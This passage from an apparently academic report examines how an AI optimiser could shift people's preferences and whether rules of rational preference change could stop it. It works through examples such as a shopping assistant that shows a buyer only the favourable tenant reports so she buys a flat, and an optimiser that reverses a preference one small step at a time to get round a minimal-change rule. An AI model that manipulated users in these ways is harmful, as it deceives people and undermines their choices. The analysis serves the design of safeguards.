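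Foresight blocks the round trip but not every money pump against changing preferences, since a similar scheme works against Ruth. Suppose she has the jazz ticket in January, and in June the dealer will offer to exchange it for the opera ticket at no charge. She knows she will accept. The dealer now offers to make the jazz ticket non-exchangeable for $10. By her January values, paying gets her $100 − $10 = $90 and not paying gets her the opera ticket, worth $80. So she pays, although she could have kept the jazz ticket for free by refusing both offers.

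It is much less clear that Ruth has been irrational. A man who buys a safe to stop his brother from selling his watch also pays to keep something he could have kept for free if his brother had left it alone. Ruth is protecting her ticket from her June self, who has different tastes.

The academic has no such excuse, because her preferences are the same at every offer. Gustafsson holds preferences constant throughout his pumps and says there seems to be nothing irrational about revising them. Although he defends money-pump arguments very thoroughly, he does not use them against preference change.

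### Keeping to a plan

Ruth might instead make a plan in January and stick to it, which Edward McClennen called resolute choice. By her January values, keeping the opera ticket is worth $80, swapping once is worth $85, and swapping twice is worth $50. A resolute Ruth would swap once and then turn the dealer away in June, even though the second swap would by then be worth $5 to her. She also wouldn't need to pay for a non-exchangeable ticket, because she could trust herself not to exchange it.

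This would stop the pumps, but it is hard to explain why Ruth should still follow the plan in June. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of resolute choice and rejects them all as answers to money pumps. In the simplest account, the resolute person acts against her own preference when the time comes. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational because her preferences are supposed to cover everything she cares about. Even if the plan served her ends when she made it, he argues, it no longer does once she prefers to deviate. He was writing about people whose preferences stay the same, and his argument is even stronger in Ruth's case because her ends have changed.

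On another account, the agent revises her preferences to fit the plan. The academic would then give up her circular preferences, as the money-pump argument requires. Ruth would go on preferring jazz, so her preferences wouldn't have changed after all. If the plan instead removes Ruth's ability to deviate, she has in effect made the ticket non-exchangeable. And if she keeps to plans only when she doesn't prefer to deviate, she will swap in June.

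On the remaining two accounts, she also has a preference for sticking to her plans. Gustafsson replies that having decided to do something is no reason to do it now, and that worrying about money already lost is the sunk-cost fallacy. This reply is less persuasive than his other objections, because many people care about keeping promises to themselves, and caring about that isn't obviously irrational.

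Even if resolute choice is rational, it would be a poor guard against manipulation. It binds Ruth in June to her January preferences, much as scoring by initial preferences binds Derek to poetry. If an optimiser had changed her preferences before January, she would be carrying out a plan based on the changed preferences.

### Two people can be pumped as well

In 1991 the philosopher David Christensen raised an objection to the third premise, in the context of belief. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and her husband thinks there is a 40% chance. A bookmaker sells her, for $55, a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and buys an identical ticket from her husband for $45. She thinks the ticket is worth $60 and he thinks it is worth $40, so both are happy with their bets. But the couple lose $10 whether or not it rains, because if it does, the $100 he owes the bookmaker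 cancels the $100 the bookmaker owes her.

If a husband and wife disagree about the weather, a bookmaker can bet with each of them so that together they are sure to lose money, but this doesn't mean they are rationally required to agree. Christensen argued that a sure loss is no better evidence of irrationality when one person's beliefs differ over time. For example, a woman who is certain what she ate for breakfast today can expect to be less certain in a year. A bookmaker could exploit the difference, but it isn't irrational for her to expect to forget a breakfast.

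The objection carries over to preferences. If Ruth loves jazz, her husband loves opera and they own one ticket between them, the dealer can charge her $15 to swap it and him $15 to swap it back. They have lost $30, though neither is irrational. If they have a joint bank account, they share the loss, so it doesn't help to reply that Ruth on her own would bear the whole loss. The money pump was supposed to provide a reason why Ruth's tastes in June should match her tastes in January even though they needn't match her husband's, so a defender of the argument still needs one.

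Comparing a changing person to two people also helps explain cases where foresight doesn't help. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who is a fervent leftist at twenty and knows he will be a fervent rightist by middle age. In a version Brian Hedden discusses, he will inherit $100,000 at sixty. At twenty he can sign a binding contract to give half to left-wing causes. At sixty he can give the other half to right-wing causes, which would cancel out the first gift.

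Suppose that, at either age, he assigns a value of 3 to a gift to the side he supports at the time and −3 to a gift to the other side, and that each gift costs him 1 in lost money.

| What he gives | Value to him at twenty | Value to him at sixty |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Only the left-wing gift | 2 | −4 |
| Only the right-wing gift | −4 | 2 |
| Both gifts | −2 | −2 |

At twenty he does better by signing, whatever he will do at sixty. He gets 2 instead of 0 if he won't give then, and −2 instead of −4 if he will. He also does better by giving at sixty, whether or not he signed. So he gives away his whole inheritance to no effect, even though he foresees this and at both ages would rather have given nothing.

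This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Hedden argues that since perfectly rational players can be in this position, a person's earlier and later selves can too. Gustafsson answers that the victim in his own pumps has the same preferences throughout and so should have no trouble cooperating with herself. That is a fair defence of the pump against the academic, but it doesn't apply to the nobleman or Ruth, whose preferences change.

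### Does rationality link one time to another?

Hedden and Sarah Moss draw a more general conclusion, known as time-slice rationality, that no fundamental norm of rationality links a person's attitudes at different times. On this view, what Ruth ought to do in June depends on her state of mind in June, and her January preferences have no more authority over her than a friend's would.

Hedden supports this by arguing that a person's options are only the decisions she can make now, so the rational "ought" never applies to a whole sequence of actions. In January, Ruth can refuse the January offer but not the June one. She could resolve to refuse the June offer, but if she expects to ignore that resolution, refusing both offers isn't among her options. She does the best she can in January and again in June, and though the result is unfortunate, none of her decisions was irrational.

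Gustafsson replies to a similar objection about the academic. He agrees that she chooses sensibly when she pays the dean, but says that her preferences are at fault, because their circular structure prevents her from relying on herself to refuse. Each of Ruth's rankings is fine taken alone, so faulting the change in her preferences in the same way would assume that changing them is a defect, which is what the argument was meant to prove.

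If time-slice rationality is right, the problem with Hume's position remains, because a manipulator can give someone an entirely new set of consistent preferences without making her irrational. That wouldn't make the manipulation acceptable, since people can wrong someone who stays perfectly rational.

Michael Bratman's work on planning is more favourable to stability. People have limited time and attention, so they benefit from settling some questions and organising the rest of life around the answers. A medical student who reconsidered her career after every bad exam might never qualify. Bratman therefore thinks that rational planners don't reopen settled questions without good reason. In later work, he adds that lasting plans and policies help to make someone a single agent over time, so a person who governs her own life has reason to keep them coherent.

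A defender of time-slice rationality can accept most of this. The student now wants to become a doctor, which gives her a reason now to ignore one bad exam. The two views disagree only once she no longer wants to be a doctor, and it is hard to believe that her old plan should then determine what she does. Bratman's norms discourage people from casually reconsidering their plans, but they don't forbid changing one's mind.

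That resistance might still slow an optimiser down, but it would protect a planted preference as well as a genuine one. If an optimiser made the student want to be a poet, and she then built her life around poetry, her new plans would give her the same kind of reason not to reconsider.

### Improvements that go round in a circle

In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker asked when a series of welcome changes could bring people back to where they began, leaving aside whether change is irrational. He wanted to judge economic policies by people's preferences even if the policies altered those preferences. If every change in a series is an improvement by people's own preferences but the series ends where it began, then "improvement" is not much use as a standard.

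Someone might prefer the jazz ticket whenever she holds the opera ticket, and the opera ticket whenever she holds the jazz ticket. Each swap is an improvement by her preferences at the time, so a dealer could charge her for as many swaps as he liked.

She lacks what this report calls status-quo-favouring preferences, which shift towards whatever situation the person is in. Von Weizsäcker defines them exactly. Let x and y be baskets of goods, and let ρ(x) be the preferences a person settles into after having x for long enough. Preferences favour the status quo if, for any x and y,

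- whenever y is preferred to x under ρ(x), y is also preferred to x under ρ(y); and
- whenever y is at least as good as x under ρ(x), y is also at least as good as x under ρ(y).

So someone living in Berlin who would prefer Paris must still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences satisfy the definition trivially.

An improvement sequence is a finite series of baskets in which the person prefers each basket to the previous one, judging by the preferences that the previous one induced. The definition immediately rules out two-step circles, such as the one with the tickets, but longer circles are harder to exclude. Joan and Peter each choose between living in towns A, B and C. The table shows how they rank the towns, best first, once they are used to living in each.

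| Used to living in | Joan's ranking | Peter's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, A, C | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B | C, B, A |

Peter and Joan both satisfy the definition. Joan, for example, prefers B to A when she is used to A, and still does when she is used to B. Peter moves from A to B, then from B to C, and stays there. Joan makes the same two moves, but from C she would rather live in A, so she returns and starts again. A removal firm could keep charging her for moves she is glad to make each time. Von Weizsäcker himself uses this pattern to show that the definition isn't enough by itself.

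His theorem rules out circles like Joan's by adding assumptions about how preferences are structured. In the basic version, a person's preferences depend only on her own past consumption, and those she has in each period are the ones induced by her basket in the period before. He then assumes:

- **Continuity.** If she prefers y to x, she still does after any sufficiently small change in either basket or in her preferences.
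- **Non-satiation.** If y contains more than x of every good that x contains, she prefers y, whatever her current preferences.
- **Regularity.** An indifference curve joins baskets that a person ranks equally. With two goods, the curves through a given basket under two different preferences either coincide completely or meet only at that basket.
- **Straightening.** With more than two goods, regularity holds in every two-dimensional slice defined by two baskets and the origin. Also, whenever x, y, z is an improvement sequence, some weighted average of x and z can replace y and leave an improvement sequence. (Von Weizsäcker calls this a "triangle inequality", because it makes detours unnecessary.)

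Under these assumptions, if preferences favour the status quo, no improvement sequence is circular. The theorem does not apply to Joan because she has only three towns to choose from, with no options in between.

The full proof is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for a special case. Suppose that a number U(x; q) measures how well off a person is with basket x when she has preferences q, and that each basket is worth most to someone who is used to it, so that U(x; ρ(x)) is at least as large as U(x; q) for every q. Along any improvement sequence x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on,

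U(x₀; ρ(x₀)) < U(x₁; ρ(x₀)) ≤ U(x₁; ρ(x₁)) < U(x₂; ρ(x₁)) ≤ U(x₂; ρ(x₂)) …

Each "<" marks a move she welcomes, and each "≤" marks her getting used to the result. The number rises with every move and never falls, so she cannot get back to x₀, where it would have to equal its starting value.

Peter's rankings fit this pattern. Suppose that when he is used to A, he rates A at 5, B at 6 and C at 4. When he is used to B, he rates A at 3, B at 7 and C at 8, and when he is used to C, he rates A at 2, B at 5 and C at 9. His welfare rises from 5 to 6 when he moves to B, to 7 as he gets used to it, to 8 when he moves to C, and to 9 as he gets used to that. No such numbers could fit Joan, because her welfare would have to keep rising even as she returned to where she started.

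This short proof relies on comparing a person's welfare under different preferences, which is as questionable here as it was when Bob's two sets of scores were added together. The full proof uses only rankings, so it needs the other assumptions.

Von Weizsäcker also proves a converse. He assumes continuity, non-satiation and no circular improvement sequences. He also assumes that, with a constant budget and prices, a person's demand eventually settles on the same basket whatever preferences she started with. It follows that her preferences favour the status quo, and that there is a fixed function V such that V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when some improvement sequence leads from x to y. In *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* (2014), he sums up the two results as an "if and only if".

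Habits give some support to the idea that real preferences favour the status quo, since people who grow up eating a lot of meat tend to go on wanting it. Von Weizsäcker accounts for the desire for variety by looking at longer periods, so that someone who alternates between meat and fish counts as having a stable taste for both. He also calls the success of Western society over several centuries "proof" of his hypothesis, and he is right to put the word in quotation marks, because economies can grow for many reasons unrelated to this property of preferences.

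V only records which baskets a person can reach by steps she would welcome, though it looks like an ordinary utility function. To treat a higher V as better, von Weizsäcker needs a further axiom, that people prefer a series of improvements to staying put even though they know their preferences will change along the way. Peter might not have this preference, because when he lives in A he ranks C last, and he gets to C only because he stops in B first.

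### What coherence buys

Even if Ruth isn't irrational, a designer could forbid an optimiser to do what the dealer did to her. The rule might forbid leading people through changes that return them to where they started with a loss they would regret at every stage. This would be worth having because it would stop a shopping assistant from earning commission by talking a customer into an exchange and then back out of it. The rule would need an exception for honest experiments, since someone who moves to the country, hates it and moves back has paid for two moves but has learned something.

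Bob's recommender would pass this test because it converts him and keeps him converted. Bob also prefers the status quo both before and after his conversion. But the conversion wasn't an improvement by his original preferences, so it isn't part of any improvement sequence. Von Weizsäcker's theorem therefore doesn't limit an optimiser that converts him without his agreement.

Von Weizsäcker counts something similar among the advantages of a market economy. He describes "preference entrepreneurs", who introduce products that most people would have rejected beforehand but come to approve of afterwards. That may be harmless when the product is a new kind of telephone, but people whose preferences favour the status quo can come to approve of many things once somebody has imposed them.

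Coherence constraints can also give an optimiser a reason to finish manipulating someone. Suppose Bob is only half converted, so he wants to see more of the theories but doesn't want to be the sort of person who believes them. If the target penalises conflict among his preferences, the optimiser can raise its score by removing his remaining doubts. If the target penalises round trips, the optimiser has a reason to prevent him from recovering.

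## Rules for revising preferences in response to information and reasons

Bob's conversion could pass tests of coherence because his preferences were coherent both before and after it. A rule of revision applies to the change itself. Given a person's old preferences and what has just happened to that person, it specifies which new preferences they should have. Philosophers have developed such rules for people who learn a fact, start to care about a different feature of their options, or acquire one new preference that conflicts with the rest.

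### Conditioning on what one learns

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a version of decision theory in which people have attitudes to propositions, such as "we will have fish tonight". Each proposition X has a probability p(X) and a desirability v(X), which measures how good it would be to learn that X is true. Something already certain is no news, so its desirability is usually set at 0. If X and Y cannot both be true, the desirability of "X or Y" is a weighted average:

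v(X or Y) = [v(X) p(X) + v(Y) p(Y)] / p(X or Y)

In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) uses this framework to work out how preferences should respond to information. In one example, a dinner guest would rather bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. Suppose she puts the chance of fish at 0.3 and values the right wine at 10 and the wrong one at −10. White wine then has a desirability of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−10) = −4, and red has a desirability of 4. She phones, and the hosts tell her it will be fish.

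Under classical conditioning, her new probability for anything is her old probability for it given fish. If A is the fact she has learned, her new desirabilities are

new v(X) = old v(X and A) − old v(A).

We subtract v(A) because A is no longer news. This guest doesn't mind whether she eats fish or meat, so v(A) is 0. White wine is now worth 10 and red −10, so she buys white.

When someone learns that A is true and updates on it, her conditional attitudes have to stay fixed. These are her present attitudes on the supposition that A is true, which may differ from the attitudes she would have if A came true. Bradley proves that if she becomes certain of A and her conditional desires given A stay the same, her new beliefs and desires must be the ones that conditioning prescribes. Her conditional attitudes can change, however, when the way she learns a fact affects her separately from the fact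 itself. People who learn about the effects of alcohol by drinking too much, or discover a snake in the house by standing on it, may change in ways that the fact alone doesn't explain.

The usual argument for conditioning is that anyone who plans to revise their beliefs in another way will accept a series of bets that guarantees a loss. Christensen's objection about the married couple applies to this argument too, but conditioning is still a plausible account of how to revise beliefs after learning a fact.

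Used as a guard against manipulation, classical conditioning would rule out what the adviser did when he wore the student down until she stopped minding rejection, because nothing she learned justified the change. But it would also rule out most growth. A pupil who comes to love mathematics for its own sake has changed a fundamental preference, and she may not have learned any fact that supported the change.

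### Changes that begin in desire

Bradley's generalised conditioning drops the requirement that every change start with a fact. It divides the possibilities into mutually exclusive cases A₁, A₂ and so on, and lets both their probabilities and their desirabilities shift. The person's attitudes conditional on each case stay fixed, and the rule works out the consequences for everything else. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, gives a simpler formula for changes that leave beliefs alone:

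new v(X) = old v(X) + Σ [new v(Aᵢ) − old v(Aᵢ)] × p(Aᵢ given X)

For example, suppose an outgoing person loses all wish for company after a bereavement, so that solitude is now worth 10 more to them and company 10 less. The value of a week in a cabin, with a 0.9 chance of solitude, rises by 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The value of a city break, with a 0.2 chance of solitude, changes by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6. If the cabin used to be worth −4 and the city 3, they are now worth 4 and −3, so this person should book the cabin.

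The formula determines how the new taste for solitude affects the choice of holiday, but not whether the taste was a good one to acquire. A drug that produced the same taste would lead to the same booking. According to Grüne-Yanoff, Bradley also proved that any change from one coherent set of beliefs and desires to another counts as generalised conditioning on some division into cases. So the extended rule forbids only incoherence, unless someone restricts in advance where changes may begin.

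Bradley wasn't trying to stop manipulators, so this doesn't count against his account. He writes in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015) that his principles "impose only conditions of consistency on agents" and don't tell anyone what to value. But a designer still has to choose between a classical rule that forbids the pupil's love of mathematics and a generalised one that would allow a hypnotist to implant it.

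### Reasons that come and go

Dietrich and List explain preference change as a change in which features of the options a person cares about. They call these features motivationally salient properties, and the set of them, M, is the person's motivational state. The person's preferences change with M, but the "weighing relation", which ranks combinations of properties, stays fixed. A person in state M finds x at least as good as y exactly when the weighing relation ranks x's combination of salient properties at least as high as y's.

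Their example is a choice between four cakes, one for each combination of sweet or not sweet and healthy or not healthy. Suppose that Alice, who asked her assistant to help her eat well, ranks them in this order: sweet and healthy, healthy only, sweet only, neither. Her preferences then depend on which properties are salient.

| Salient to Alice | Her ranking of the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet healthy, plain healthy, sweet unhealthy, plain unhealthy |
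| Health only | The two healthy cakes tie for first place |
| Sweetness only | The two sweet cakes tie for first place |
| Neither | All four tie |

The theory rests on two axioms:

1. If two options have the same salient properties, the person is indifferent between them.
2. If more properties become salient but neither option has any of them, the person's preference between those two options stays the same.

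Dietrich and List prove that preferences satisfy both axioms exactly when a single weighing relation generates them all. (The proof assumes that whenever two motivational states are possible, so is the state containing only what they have in common.)

These axioms do exclude some changes. Given her weighing relation, Alice can never come to prefer the plain unhealthy cake to a healthy one, whatever she is thinking about. But the axioms also exclude some changes that people welcome. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a student whose weighing relation puts any course with a lot of mathematics below a course with no salient properties, so no shift in salience could make her choose a course for its mathematics. They see no principle of rationality that would require her always to weigh reasons the same way, and it is hard to think of one.

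The axioms do not determine which properties are salient. When Alice has both sweetness and health in mind, she prefers the plain healthy cake to the sweet unhealthy one. If health stops being salient, she prefers the sweet one. An assistant that soothes her worries about her health may cause this change without telling her anything new, and both axioms allow it. Dietrich and List designed an earlier version of the theory, in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2009), for changes that come from experience or psychological shifts instead of information.

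An optimiser may be able to influence Alice's choice without changing what she cares about. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2015), Dietrich and List allow salient properties to depend on the context as well as on the option. Being the cheapest cake on the menu would be such a property, and whoever writes the menu decides which cake has it.

A designer could reply by adding a rule about salience, since the theory can compare the properties a person responds to in some context with those they ought to respond to. If Alice ought to consider health whenever she chooses food, her new preference rests on the wrong reasons. But someone has to decide which properties people ought to respond to. Dietrich and List show that self-interest, utilitarianism and John Rawls's theory of justice would each produce a different list, and the two axioms give no reason to choose between them.

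### Changing as little as possible

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson adapted a standard logical model of belief revision to preferences. In his model, a person who acquires a new preference should restore consistency while changing as little else as possible.

Grüne-Yanoff illustrates this with someone who prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After trying both menus, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. She can't simply add this preference to the old ones, because together they would form a circle. There are three consistent rankings that include it:

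- Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan, which reverses two of her three pairwise preferences;
- Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi, which also reverses two;
- Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan, which reverses all three.

Minimal change rules out the last of these and leaves a tie between the others. Hansson also lets the modeller mark some preferences to be changed before the rest, which might break the tie.

Grüne-Yanoff defends this conservatism by arguing that revising preferences takes effort, that old preferences can preserve the results of reasoning the person has since forgotten, and that plans and personal identity depend on some stability. He doesn't think the conservatism should be absolute. If the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants were very similar, for example because both had a Pakistani chef, turning against one would be a reason to turn against the other, and the third ranking might be the best.

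The rule places no restriction on the new preference that starts a revision, so an optimiser can get round it by working in small steps. Suppose the optimiser is set to reverse the diner's ranking of Afghan, Bangladeshi, Chinese. It first gets her to prefer Bangladeshi to Afghan, which gives Bangladeshi, Afghan, Chinese. It then gets her to prefer Chinese to Afghan, which gives Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan. Finally, it gets her to prefer Chinese to Bangladeshi, which gives Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan. Each step reverses only one pair, the smallest possible change, but together they produce the complete reversal that the rule excluded when she made the change in one go.

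Strohmaier and Messerli try to say when a preference should change at all. They imagine two medical students, Doyle and Paris, who prefer medicine to physics equally strongly. Both see a patient die, and neither learns anything relevant from it, but Doyle switches to physics while Paris stays. They propose that Paris is more committed, meaning that it would take a more intense experience to change her preference. This is different from how much she wants to study medicine, since people can want something intensely and soon stop wanting it. Commitment seems a real feature of people, but an optimiser could still change a committed person's preference by supplying a sufficiently intense experience. It could use information about how committed Paris was to work out how intense that experience would need to be.

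### An optimiser that tells only the truth

Classical conditioning looks the hardest of the three rules to exploit, because it allows only changes that follow from what a person learns. So suppose a designer requires an assistant to tell only the truth and to change people's preferences only in ways that conditioning allows.

Clara is deciding whether to buy a flat. She thinks the flat is equally likely to be sound or to have hidden faults. Buying it is worth 10 to her if it is sound and −20 if it isn't, and not buying is worth 0. The expected value of buying is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5, so she prefers not to buy.

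The assistant's score is the value that Clara expects from her choice when she makes it, and this is the only flat it can offer her. The assistant has ten reports from former tenants, four favourable and six unfavourable. Clara knows that each tenant independently writes a favourable report with probability 0.6 if the flat is sound and 0.4 if it is faulty. Each favourable report should therefore multiply her odds that the flat is sound by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

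The assistant shows her the four favourable reports, one at a time. Her probability that the flat is sound rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.692, 0.771 and then 0.835. She already prefers buying after the second report, but the assistant continues because its score is still rising. After the fourth, buying is worth 0.835 × 10 + 0.165 × (−20), or about 5.1, and she buys. If she had seen all ten reports, her probability that the flat is sound would have been 0.308, and buying would have been worth −10.8.

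Every report was genuine, and Clara drew the right conclusion from each, given her belief that the assistant chose reports at random. That belief was false, but conditioning is a rule for updating beliefs and doesn't require the initial ones to be true. Her fundamental preferences didn't change either, since she wanted a sound flat throughout.

The assistant doesn't even need to hide the bad reports. If Clara waited for all ten, conditioning would lead her to the same final belief whatever order they arrived in. But if she sees the favourable ones first, she may sign before she gets to the others. Even if she reads on, buying looks better than not buying until she reaches the third unfavourable report.

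### Should the rule cover how evidence is chosen?

A defender of conditioning can say that Clara misapplied the rule. Bradley says that a person must condition on "all and everything that is learnt". Clara learned what four tenants thought, but she also learned that the assistant had chosen to show her those four. People's choices can themselves be evidence. In one of Bradley's examples, someone hears that a man is going to take the bus and infers that he probably knows it is reliable.

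Suppose Clara knows that the assistant looks for four favourable reports and shows them to her if it finds them. She then learns only that at least four of the ten reports were favourable. The chance of this is about 0.945 if the flat is sound and 0.618 if it isn't, so her odds that the flat is sound go up by a factor of only 1.53.

| What Clara takes into account | Chance that the flat is sound | Value of buying |
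|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | −5 |
| Four favourable reports, which she thinks are a random sample | 0.835 | 5.1 |
| The same four, knowing that the assistant looked for them | 0.605 | −1.9 |
| All ten reports | 0.308 | −10.8 |

If Clara knows how the assistant selects reports, she keeps her money. If she knew that it showed her every favourable report it had, she could work out that the other six were unfavourable and reach 0.308 without reading them.

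This reply is right about what Clara should do if she knows the assistant's policy, but her protection then depends on a belief that the assistant can influence. The assistant could add one unfavourable report to look balanced. If she took the five reports for a random sample, she would put the chance of a sound flat at 0.771, and buying would still be worth about 3.1. An assistant that had learned from thousands of buyers which reports to show might also have a policy that nobody, including its designers, could describe to her.

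Putting the requirement on the assistant would be safer. A designer could make it show all the reports, or select them without regard to which conclusion they support. Either would have protected Clara from this trick. But most advisers have an unlimited supply of facts to choose from, so someone has to decide which are relevant. An assistant that had to sample fairly from the tenants' reports might still gain by showing her those reports instead of a surveyor's.

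A requirement of this kind is also no longer a rule about how people should revise their preferences. If a friend of Clara's had drawn four reports from the pile at random and all four had been favourable, Clara would have learned the same facts, drawn the same conclusions and bought the same flat. A rule based only on her attitudes before and after, and on the content of the reports, therefore cannot allow the friend's help and forbid the assistant's. The two cases differ in what would have happened if the reports had been different, and in what each helper could have predicted. The assistant knew which way the reports would move Clara before it showed her the first one, while the friend did not.

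## The reflection principle and learning that cannot be rigged

The reflection principle concerns predictable changes of mind, like the one Clara's assistant brought about. Anyone who can foresee that good evidence will make them more confident tomorrow has a reason to be more confident today. Someone who is only learning should therefore not expect their confidence to rise or fall on average. Some philosophers have extended this idea from beliefs to desires. AI researchers reached a similar condition when they asked how a machine could learn what people want without steering them towards a convenient answer.

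### Expecting to change one's mind

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, on which people should treat their future selves as experts. Let Cr₀ stand for a person's present credences (her degrees of belief) and Cr₁ for her credences at some later time. For any claim A and any number r, the principle requires that

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

In other words, on the supposition that she will later believe A to degree r, she should believe it to degree r now.

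By the ordinary rules of probability, her present credence in A is an average of her credences on each such supposition, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

Cr₀(A) = Σ Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) × Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = r)

The principle lets us replace the first term in the sum with r, which gives

Cr₀(A) = Σ r × Cr₀(Cr₁(A) = r) = E₀[Cr₁(A)].

So her present credence equals the expected value of her future credence. Statisticians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

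Suppose Clara's friend is about to draw one tenant's report at random. Clara thinks the flat is equally likely to be sound or faulty, so the chance of a favourable report is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. Her credence that the flat is sound will rise to 0.6 if the report is favourable and fall to 0.4 if it isn't, and the average is the 0.5 she started with.

Clara's credence can still be more likely to rise than to fall. If she knows that the assistant will show her four favourable reports whenever it can find them, her credence has a 78% chance of rising to 0.605 and a 22% chance of falling to 0.125. The average, weighted by these chances, is also 0.5, because the fall is less likely but larger.

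### The bets and the drug

The best-known argument for the reflection principle is that people who violate it will accept bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose Clara thinks there is a 50% chance that a smooth estate agent will have talked her up to a credence of 0.8 by tomorrow. She also thinks that his success would be no evidence about the flat, so on the supposition that he succeeds, her credence that it is sound is still 0.5. A bookmaker deals in tickets that pay $100 if the flat is sound, and offers her three bets:

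- Today he buys a ticket from her for $50, on the understanding that the sale is off if the estate agent fails.
- Also today, he agrees to pay her $15 if the estate agent succeeds, and she agrees to pay him $15 if the estate agent fails.
- Tomorrow, if the estate agent has succeeded, he sells her an identical ticket for $80.

Each bet is fair by her credences when she makes it. If the estate agent fails, she loses $15. If he succeeds, she loses $30 on the two tickets, whose payouts cancel out, and wins $15 on the side bet, so she again loses $15.

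But Clara seems sensible. She expects someone to talk her into something and discounts it in advance. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, sorts the counterexamples to the principle into six types, several of which share this pattern. In one example, from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99% sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she is about to take LSQ should not become 99% sure of this now. In another, a woman eating spaghetti knows that she will forget tonight's dinner and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. It would be absurd for her to lower her credence that she is eating spaghetti to 0.1 while looking at the plate.

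Another of these examples is closer to manipulation. Persi is a magician so eloquent that he can convince anyone that he knows how a coin landed. A listener is 90% sure that he does know, and if he doesn't, he is guessing. The reflection principle requires her to be certain of heads on the supposition that Persi will make her certain of it, but the right credence is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, reports that some philosophers concluded from the implausibility of reflection that something is wrong with all such arguments from bets made at different times. Van Fraassen (1995) defended a more general version of the principle without relying on bets. He noted that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would derange him.

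Briggs keeps the principle but restricts it. People must obey it if they are certain that they will update by conditioning and that what they learn will be true. Given some idealising assumptions, such as that people know their own credences, this restricted version follows from the axioms of probability. For everyone else, Briggs derives a correction:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is the amount by which the person expects r to exceed what her evidence will support. For Persi's listener, D is 0.05. For Clara and the estate agent, it is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. On this view, the sure loss shows that Clara doubts her future self, but not that her present beliefs are inconsistent. That seems right, since the estate agent's influence is at fault and she has allowed for it.

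The restricted principle gives a possible test for manipulation. If people can foresee that a conversation will shift their credence on average, they do not expect it to work only by giving them evidence. But a designer using this test has to decide whose expectations to use. The assistant with the four favourable reports passes if the test uses Clara's expectations, because she thought the reports would be a random sample and so expected no shift in her credence on average. It would fail if the test used the assistant's expectations, but so would anyone who told the lottery player which ticket had won, because a person who knows the answer can always predict which way the news will shift the credence of someone who doesn't.

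### Measuring predictable changes

An outside observer can also do the predicting, and researchers have recently applied such a test to language models. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had models reason about three kinds of question: forecasts of real events, contentious opinions from an online debating forum, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. A separate model rated how strongly the text supported a claim, from 0 to 1, at the start of the reasoning and again at the end. The researchers then fitted a straight line to the results:

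change in belief = β₁ × initial belief + β₀ + error

If the models changed their beliefs only in response to evidence, β₁ should be 0. Violations were widespread, and models that initially leaned one way tended to end up leaning further that way. On questions with known answers, this entrenchment was associated with less accurate conclusions.

One could run the same regression on people's opinions before and after they talk to an assistant. The martingale property requires both β₀ and β₁ to be 0, so checking β₁ alone could miss a push from the assistant. If the assistant moved everyone 0.1 towards the same conclusion, whatever they had thought at first, β₁ would be 0 and the push would appear only in β₀.

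*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same property to a language model's successive answers. If the property holds, the model's predictions must eventually settle. This helps measure the model's uncertainty, though the predictions could still settle on something false.

### From belief to desire

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, proposed a matching principle for desire. If Des₀(X) is how strongly a person wants X now, and Des₁(X) is how strongly she will want it later, then

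Des₀(X) = E₀[Des₁(X)].

Ruth violates this principle. In January she values a ticket for next year's opera season at $80, though she knows that by June she will value it at $100.

The principle allows foreseeable changes of taste because it applies only to present and future desires about the same thing. Someone can like bananas today and know that she will like oranges tomorrow. But she violates the principle if she prefers a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will prefer an orange for that lunch.

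Arntzenius offers a money pump in support, but he has a better argument for a weaker principle, that merely learning something should never produce a violation. He imagines a friend who shares your utilities, started with your beliefs, and has since learned more. The friend isn't allowed to tell you what she learned, but she can advise you what to do. Surely you should follow her advice. Your future self is in the same position as the friend if she differs from you only in having learned more.

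This argument works because there is something for the better-informed person to be right about. Let V(X) be how good X really is by a standard that stays fixed, and suppose that a person's utility for X is always her current estimate of V(X). Her expected future estimate is then her present estimate:

E₀[E₁[V(X)]] = E₀[V(X)]

Suppose Ruth's tastes are stable but she doesn't know how good next year's operas will be. She thinks the season is equally likely to be superb, which would make the ticket worth $120 to her, or dull, which would make it worth $40, so she values the ticket at $80. When the company announces its programme, she will value it at either $120 or $40, and the average is still $80. If she knew that the announcement would leave her valuing the ticket at $100 on average, she would have no reason to wait before raising her estimate.

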